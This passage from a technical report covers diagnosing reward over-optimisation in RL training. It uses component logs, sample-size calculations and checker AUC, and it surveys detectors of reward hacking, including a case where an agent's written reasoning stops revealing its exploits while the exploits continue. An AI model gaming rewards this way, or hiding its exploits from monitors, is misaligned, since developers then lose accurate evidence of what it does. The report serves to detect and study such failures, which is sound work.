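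Lee and colleagues added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time on the package task and the hardest tabletop task. Reusing the best agent from the previous round changed little. Adding video analysis then raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The gain in success is the stronger evidence, because the benchmark measures it independently. A language model rates alignment from videos, and RDA chooses between rewards in the same way, so the two models may share biases that people don't have. The researchers didn't check the ratings against those of human raters.

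### Which component drives a decision

A component log records the reward each rollout received from each component. Value decomposition also shows how much reward the agent expects from each component, and which of those expectations affect its next action. It applies to agents that learn a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation and then following the current policy.

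MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a network to make one prediction for each component instead of a single prediction for the total. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the prediction:

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

The researchers measure a component's influence by calculating how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if that component's prediction were removed. Because the predictions are added together, this change depends only on the component's weight and on how steeply its prediction changes with the action.

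Suppose a lander's expected reward for staying upright is 50 points whether or not it fires its engine. Its expected reward for landing is 3 points if it fires the engine and 1 if it doesn't. Staying upright supplies nearly all the expected reward but doesn't affect the decision, because it is worth the same either way.

In a simulated Moon landing, the agent's predictions matched the rewards it received for most components, but its prediction for the landing reward stayed flat at the end of each attempt. The simulator gave that reward only many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input for how long the lander had been still, and the prediction improved. The influence records also showed that the rewards meant to guide position, angle and speed still had a large effect late in training, which may mean the agent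 relied on them too much.

In a second example, a two-legged robot had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. The team started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, which significantly increased early progress. The robot eventually learned to walk without this change, but more slowly. Knox and colleagues suggested the same remedy for self-driving cars that learn never to move.

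Splitting the prediction made learning harder, and a simple version performed significantly worse than the standard algorithm. With two corrections, the method slightly outperformed the standard algorithm across eight environments. The predictions are still the agent's estimates and can be wrong. In the landing task, the agent sometimes predicted a positive reward from the crash component, which can only be negative or zero. The estimates also apply only to the current policy, so they can't be used to forecast what the agent would learn under different weights.

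GRPO has no Q-function to split, so the influence measure doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent is a component's share of the variance in the advantage.

### From a log to a diagnosis

In this invented run, an assistant answers questions by searching the web. It receives a separate score of 1 or 0 for answering correctly, for citing a source, and for using no more than two searches, and each score has a weight of 1. To keep the calculations simple, every group in this example contains the same mix of answers as the whole batch.

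| Log entry (invented data) | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Correct answer | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Source cited | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| No more than two searches | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers that cite a source and use few searches | 25% | 48% | 74% |
| Correctness's share of the variance in the advantage | −7% | −7% | −8% |
| Average total of correct answers | 1.27 | 1.61 | 1.86 |
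| Average total of wrong answers | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.94 |

The component averages show that correctness falls by 0.23 while the other two components rise by a combined 0.83, so the total rises by 0.60. The profile counts show that quick, wrong answers with citations replaced the correct ones.

The last three rows help explain why. Wrong answers have a higher average total than correct ones at every checkpoint, so the updates tend to favour them. This was true even at step 0, before any training, but the gap was only about 0.10. Its standard error would be about 0.04 even with 1,000 rollouts, so a small batch might not have revealed it.

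The third view doesn't fit this run well. At step 0, the three components have standard deviations of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50, so they already have roughly the influence the designer intended. Normalising them separately would barely change the advantages, and correct answers would still be at a disadvantage. The conflict is between correctness and using few searches, which have a correlation of −0.86. The assistant usually makes more than two searches on the questions it gets right.

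To test the first view, the engineer has to read the rollouts. Suppose they read 50 of the quick wrong answers and find that nearly all the sources are genuine and relevant, but the assistant stopped searching before it found what it needed. The citation and search components are then measuring what they should. If the sources were irrelevant, the citation check would be a flawed proxy.

That leaves the second view, which predicts many wrong answers with high totals. But the log doesn't rule out a simple error in the weights. Any weight above about 1.11 for correctness would have given correct answers the higher average total at all three checkpoints, as would giving the other two rewards only for correct answers. An engineer can check this by re-scoring the saved rollouts, but would have to retrain the model to see how it responds to either change.

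The next table lists the patterns that point to each view and the experiment that would test the diagnosis.

| Pattern in the log | View it supports | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One component keeps rising after correctness peaks, and its highest-scoring answers are poor | The component has passed its proxy point | Train on that component alone |
| Bad and good profiles have similar totals, and components conflict or overlap | The addition is at fault | Keep the components but combine them differently |
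| Correctness varies little within groups and has a much smaller share of the variance than of the weights | The algorithm has changed the weights | Normalise each component separately |
| Failed attempts earn most of the secondary rewards | The addition is at fault, because it pays for good behaviour without success | Pay secondary rewards only on success |
| Every component rises | None | Measure the outcome separately |

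A single run can show more than one of these patterns, as the search assistant's does, so the table gives only hypotheses to test.

### When every component is a proxy

Apart from response length and the saved text, every entry in a component log is calculated from the component scores. Two models that produce the same reward profiles equally often therefore have identical scores in the log, even if they differ in ways no component measures. Suppose 80% of answers from each of two search assistants are correct, cite a source and use few searches. The cited page supports the claim in 90% of one assistant's answers and 50% of the other's. Averages, correlations, profile counts and shares of the variance don't show this difference in how often the citations support the claims.

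If training turns the first assistant into the second while the three components improve, every curve in the log will look healthy, as DeepSeek's helpfulness reward did. More detailed statistics wouldn't help, because the scores never contained the missing information.

A separate task score can also miss part of the intended outcome. In another Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and gave written advice on its movement. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting humanoid to the one with the best task score, even though it ran more slowly. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the task score didn't measure.

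Component logs can therefore reveal a decline only when one of the components measures what is getting worse. To detect a decline in the two search assistants, someone would have to read the cited pages or add an unrewarded check of whether those pages support the answers. Training would not directly optimise that check's score, but the evidence of a decline would come from a separate measurement rather than the reward.

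## Whether the measure of the intended outcome can itself be trusted

Every view of where the fault lies depends on a measure of the outcome that is separate from the summed reward, but the views differ on how far that measure can be trusted. If sound components fail only because of how designers add or normalise them, correctness on fresh problems is a good measure, and its main weakness is noise in small samples. A gated reward also needs a reliable test of success, because that test determines when the secondary components count. On the first view discussed in this report, the separate measure is just another proxy, which may be biased from the start and will get worse if developers begin to optimise for it.

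### How many questions it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a model's true success rate falls from 26.8% to 19.9% between two checkpoints, so that it loses about a quarter of its correct answers. An evaluation with n questions measures a success rate p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 36 questions, the score at each checkpoint has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the fall. The worse checkpoint would score higher about one time in five.

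A common standard for planning a test is that it should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real change 80% of the time. If the two checkpoints answer independent samples of questions, and their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each sample needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate. At these rates, detecting a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% requires roughly 590 questions per checkpoint.

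| Questions per checkpoint | Standard error at 26.8% | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7.4 points | 10% |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 21% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 73% |
| 590 | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 96% |

Repeated attempts at the same question are not independent samples. If a model attempts 36 questions 16 times each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 576 results are equivalent to only about 68 independent results for estimating performance on new questions (576 / (1 + 15 × 0.5)).

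Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both scores alike. Let b be the share of questions that only the earlier checkpoint solves, and c the share that only the later one solves. The fall is b − c, and the test needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

If b is 11.0% and c is 4.1%, about 240 questions are enough. If whether one checkpoint answers a question correctly is unrelated to whether the other does, b is 21.5% and c is 14.6%, and roughly 590 questions are again needed.

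Testing many checkpoints requires more questions. An engineer who compares ten later checkpoints with the first, each at the 5% level, has a more than 5% chance of at least one false alarm. That chance would be 40% if the comparisons were independent, and is somewhat lower in practice because they share a baseline. Using a 0.5% level for each comparison keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but raises the number of questions needed with independent samples from about 590 to about 1,000.

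Another option is to wait for several declines in a row before stopping a run. *EvalStop* proposes this for clusters where many training jobs share processors. It stops a job after k consecutive drops in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations that mixed healthy and reward-hacking runs, it stopped 99% of the hacking runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones.

Those rates depend on how noisy the simulated scores were. If a model's true success rate is flat and its scores vary independently around it, any four successive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in falling order. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of three declines in a row at least once is about 23%.

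### A ranking that changed with more questions

Verma chose checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. When Verma repeated the evaluation with 500 questions per dataset, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking, but the version of the agent that had looked best in its family remained the best.

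Chance can explain both drops. A model with a true success rate of 55.6% gets 20 of 36 questions right on average, so a score of 66.7% requires only four more correct answers. The checkpoint also stood out because of its high scores, so a lower result on new questions was to be expected.

Verma now uses 500 questions per dataset to choose checkpoints and recommends 1,000 for publishing small differences. He argues that 500 questions can resolve a gap of 5 points because the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points, but that margin applies to a single score near 50%. The margin for a difference between two independent scores is 6.2 points, and a test with 500 questions per checkpoint would detect a true gap of 5 points only about 35% of the time. Using the same questions for both checkpoints would raise that detection rate.

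A larger sample doesn't correct differences in how the evaluation works. For the best version, Verma reports an overall score of 30.8% from one 500-question evaluation and about 23.1% from a later one, and hasn't settled which is authoritative. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 8 points at that sample size. When an evaluation doesn't reproduce, Verma's guide advises checking the sample size, the settings used to generate answers and the program that extracts the final answer.

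### When a better model makes a checker look worse

Even a reliable measure of overall success can mislead an engineer who uses it to judge one component. Suppose a trained checker scores whether answers have the required format. The engineer might test whether the checker still works by comparing its scores with overall success on the model's latest answers, and retrain it if the agreement gets worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that the agreement can get worse because the model has improved.

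They measure agreement by AUC (area under the curve), the statistic Pan and colleagues used for their detectors. Here it is the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions: F, the right format, and M, the right answer. Some failures have the wrong format. The rest, a share q of all failures, have the right format but the wrong answer. Since AUC compares a random success with a random failure, it is an average over the two kinds:

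AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC when the failures are badly formatted, which is the mistake the checker is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC when the failures are well formatted. A perfect format checker has an A_own of 1. But it gives every well-formatted answer the same score, so its A_cross is 0.5 and its overall AUC is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

If 20 of every 100 failures are well formatted, the perfect checker has an AUC of 0.90. If the model then learns the format and 96 of every 100 remaining failures are well formatted, the checker's AUC falls to 0.52.

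This happened on the GSM8K word problems when Cieślak and Łubiński trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Measurement on GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that succeed overall | 0.302 | 0.647 |
| Share of answers in the required format | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Share of failures in the required format (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format checker's AUC against overall success | 0.919 | 0.506 |
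| Perfect format checker's AUC against overall success | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| Format checker's AUC on badly formatted failures (A_own) | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The model's success rate more than doubled while the format checker's AUC fell almost to chance. The checker still separated good formatting from bad almost perfectly, but an engineer who saw only the drop in AUC might conclude that the format component had passed its proxy point.

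Knowing q doesn't always narrow the range of possible values for A_own. For a given overall AUC, the lowest possible A_own is (AUC − q)/(1 − q), reached when A_cross is 1. Before training, the average figures put A_own between 0.90 and 1. After training, the formula gives a negative number, so the overall AUC is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1.

Overall AUC can even favour the worse of two checkers. In an engine-design task, a learned checker for feasibility had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, against 1 and 0.5 for a perfect checker. The learned checker is slightly worse at its own job, but its scores happen to contain a little information about the other condition. It gets the higher overall AUC once q exceeds

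0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64

where the two numbers are the differences in A_own and A_cross. After training, q was 0.970, and the learned checker did score higher, at 0.532 against 0.515. This reversal didn't occur on GSM8K, because the format checker's A_cross was below 0.5.

Cieślak and Łubiński then tested what happens when someone acts on the misleading score. Language models generated signal-processing programs for heart recordings, and a checker assessed whether each program was valid and fitted the limits on delay, computation and memory. They trained the language models, then retrained the checkers on the new outputs. The next table gives each checker's AUC for its own component, measured on outputs the language models produced before training.

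| Checker | Llama outputs, neural network | Llama outputs, decision trees | Phi outputs, neural network | Phi outputs, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on labels for the component | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on component labels, with old outputs added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

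Retraining on overall success damaged every checker, and the damage affected decisions. When the team used the checkers to help choose the best of 16 proposals, the share of chosen proposals that broke the limits rose on average from 14.8% to 17.9%. Most of the original 14.8% was unavoidable, because some sets of 16 contained no proposal within the limits. Overall AUC, which had prompted the retraining, rose in two of the four settings and fell in the other two.

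Correct labels for the component weren't always enough, because the trained models rarely broke the limits. In the Llama runs, no usable set of proposals contained one that broke them, so the new data gave the checker no examples of what to reject. Adding old outputs restored those examples.

The fix is therefore to test a checker on failures of its own component and keep such failures in its training data. At a q of 0.96, an engineer would have to examine about 2,500 of a trained model's failures to find 100 with bad formatting, so it is easier to save some from early in training. If only overall AUCs are available, an engineer can still calculate A_own and A_cross from two test sets with different known values of q, because the identity gives one equation for each set. For example, an AUC of 0.90 at a q of 0.2 and an AUC of 0.60 at a q of 0.8 imply an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5. Both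 sets must come from the same pool of outputs, since a checker's accuracy can differ between checkpoints.

These experiments used small checkers, and the retraining study covered one benchmark with four main settings. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any developer runs this exact cycle of testing and retraining. They also report a case where the same symptom had the opposite cause. A separate generator learned to exploit errors in the engine checker, which rated its designs 0.9999 for feasibility when only 1.8% were feasible. A fall in overall AUC is a reason to test the component directly, but it doesn't show whether the checker is at fault.

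### Warning signs that need fewer outcome labels

Judging the true outcome of hundreds of answers at every checkpoint takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for warning signs that are easier to measure. Wang and colleagues' survey describes evaluator stress tests, which examine the reward model instead of the outcome. These tests alter the trained model's answers in controlled ways, changing only the formatting in some cases and damaging the content in others, and measure how much the reward changes.

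In an invented example, an answer scores 0.80. The score falls to 0.55 without the headings, but only to 0.78 without a necessary step in the argument. The reward depends far more on the headings than on the argument, so a recent rise in reward may come from better-looking answers. The rise would be easier to trust if removing the step had lowered the score by 0.30 and removing the headings had lowered it by 0.02.

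Wang and colleagues classify stress tests as a way to detect the exploitation of surface features such as formatting and length, but report no detection or false-alarm rates for them. The tests can find only weaknesses someone thought to probe. They also depend on the alterations working as intended. For example, deleting a redundant step should leave the score unchanged, so the deleted step must actually be redundant.

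Once several reward models have been trained, measuring their disagreement needs no new labels. If five models trained to judge the same quality score an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, at least some of those scores are wrong. Rising disagreement during training suggests that the policy has moved towards answers the reward models can't judge reliably. Coste and colleagues had success with penalising disagreement, but their result doesn't establish how often disagreement would give a correct warning, or how often it would flag answers that are merely unusual. Measuring disagreement also misses any mistake that all the models share.

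Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, look for signs of over-optimisation inside a reward model. Their model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predicts human preferences from that list alone. Training penalises information that doesn't help the prediction. They found that the latent representations of over-optimised answers tend to lie far from those of the starting model's answers.

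Their alarm score, the Cluster Separation Index, takes three steps to calculate. First, an algorithm groups the trained model's answers into clusters. Next, it measures the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer from the starting model. Finally, it multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, |Cᵢ|, and adds the results:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| × dᵢ

In an invented example, 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, so the index is 10. Later, 90 remain there and the other 10 form a new cluster at a distance of 5. The index rises to 9 + 50 = 59, although 90 of the answers haven't moved.

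In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, as outliers appeared in the latent space. Miao and colleagues checked the method on 16 datasets, using GPT-4 to label an answer over-optimised if it was excessively cautious, strayed from the request or contained a lot of repetitive text. In plots, most of the answers labelled over-optimised appeared among the outliers, but the team did not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The labels also cover only the kinds of failure that the researchers described to GPT-4.

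The index can monitor training that uses any reward model, but it must be computed in InfoRM's latent space, because outliers in ordinary reward models were only weakly related to over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it warns with some delay and requires running the model on test prompts. Like KL divergence and the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested, it measures how far the model has moved but not whether it has improved.

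Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, do report detection and false-alarm rates. They trained a small network of about 14 million parameters on records of AI agents working at the command line, each labelled as an exploit or not. They tested it on 690 records from tasks it hadn't seen.

| Detector | Information available | AUC | Exploits caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
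|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Actions and written reasoning | 0.951 | 71.3% |
| Small network | Actions and written reasoning | 0.947 | 83.0% |
| Small network | Reasoning removed at test time | 0.621 | 8.5% |
| Small network retrained without reasoning | Actions only | 0.763 | 22.8% |

The small network matched the judge at roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimated cost, but only when it could use the agent's written reasoning. Training can remove the evidence from that reasoning while the behaviour continues, as in Google's small run. The detection rates may also differ for exploits that arise during training, because the test used exploits from agents that researchers had prompted to cheat, and another language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking.

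A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. If 100 of 10,000 rollouts are exploits, the detector catches 83 of them and also flags 495 rollouts that are not exploits, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. The overall alarm rate is still useful for following a trend, since it would rise from 5.8% when 1% of rollouts are exploits to 12.8% when 10% are. An engineer can estimate the share of exploits from the alarm rate, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same throughout training.

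In programming tasks, held-out tests, which the agent never sees, are an obvious way to measure the outcome. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for edits to the test files with one another and with human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

### When developers choose checkpoints by the held-out score

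Developers keep a held-out score out of the reward, but if they use it to pick a checkpoint, they will tend to pick one whose score is too high by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 26.8%, and each score has an independent sampling error. The best of the 20 scores would average about 41% with 36 questions and about 30.5% with 500. The exaggeration is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they then share part of the error.

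Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but it can't correct the choice. That choice may have eliminated a better checkpoint that scored low by chance.

Testing on new questions doesn't correct a bias in the measure itself. If a language-model judge overrates long answers, selecting checkpoints by its scores favours those that write long answers, and the judge will overrate their answers to new questions too. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of single answers. It puts less optimisation pressure on the measure than training does, because it can only choose among models that training has already produced. The pressure grows when developers also use the score to adjust reward weights, choose data and decide which runs to continue.

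Wang and colleagues caution that warning signs are also vulnerable when developers use them to stop runs early or add them to the training objective. Keeping a measure out of training may not fully protect it either. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that, in small, preliminary experiments, training against one monitor sometimes weakened others not used in training.

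A team can limit these problems by using one set of questions for routine monitoring, another for choosing checkpoints, and a third only once, after it has made all its choices. Judging the third set by a different method, such as having people read the answers and check the sources, helps keep a bias in the automatic score out of the final result.
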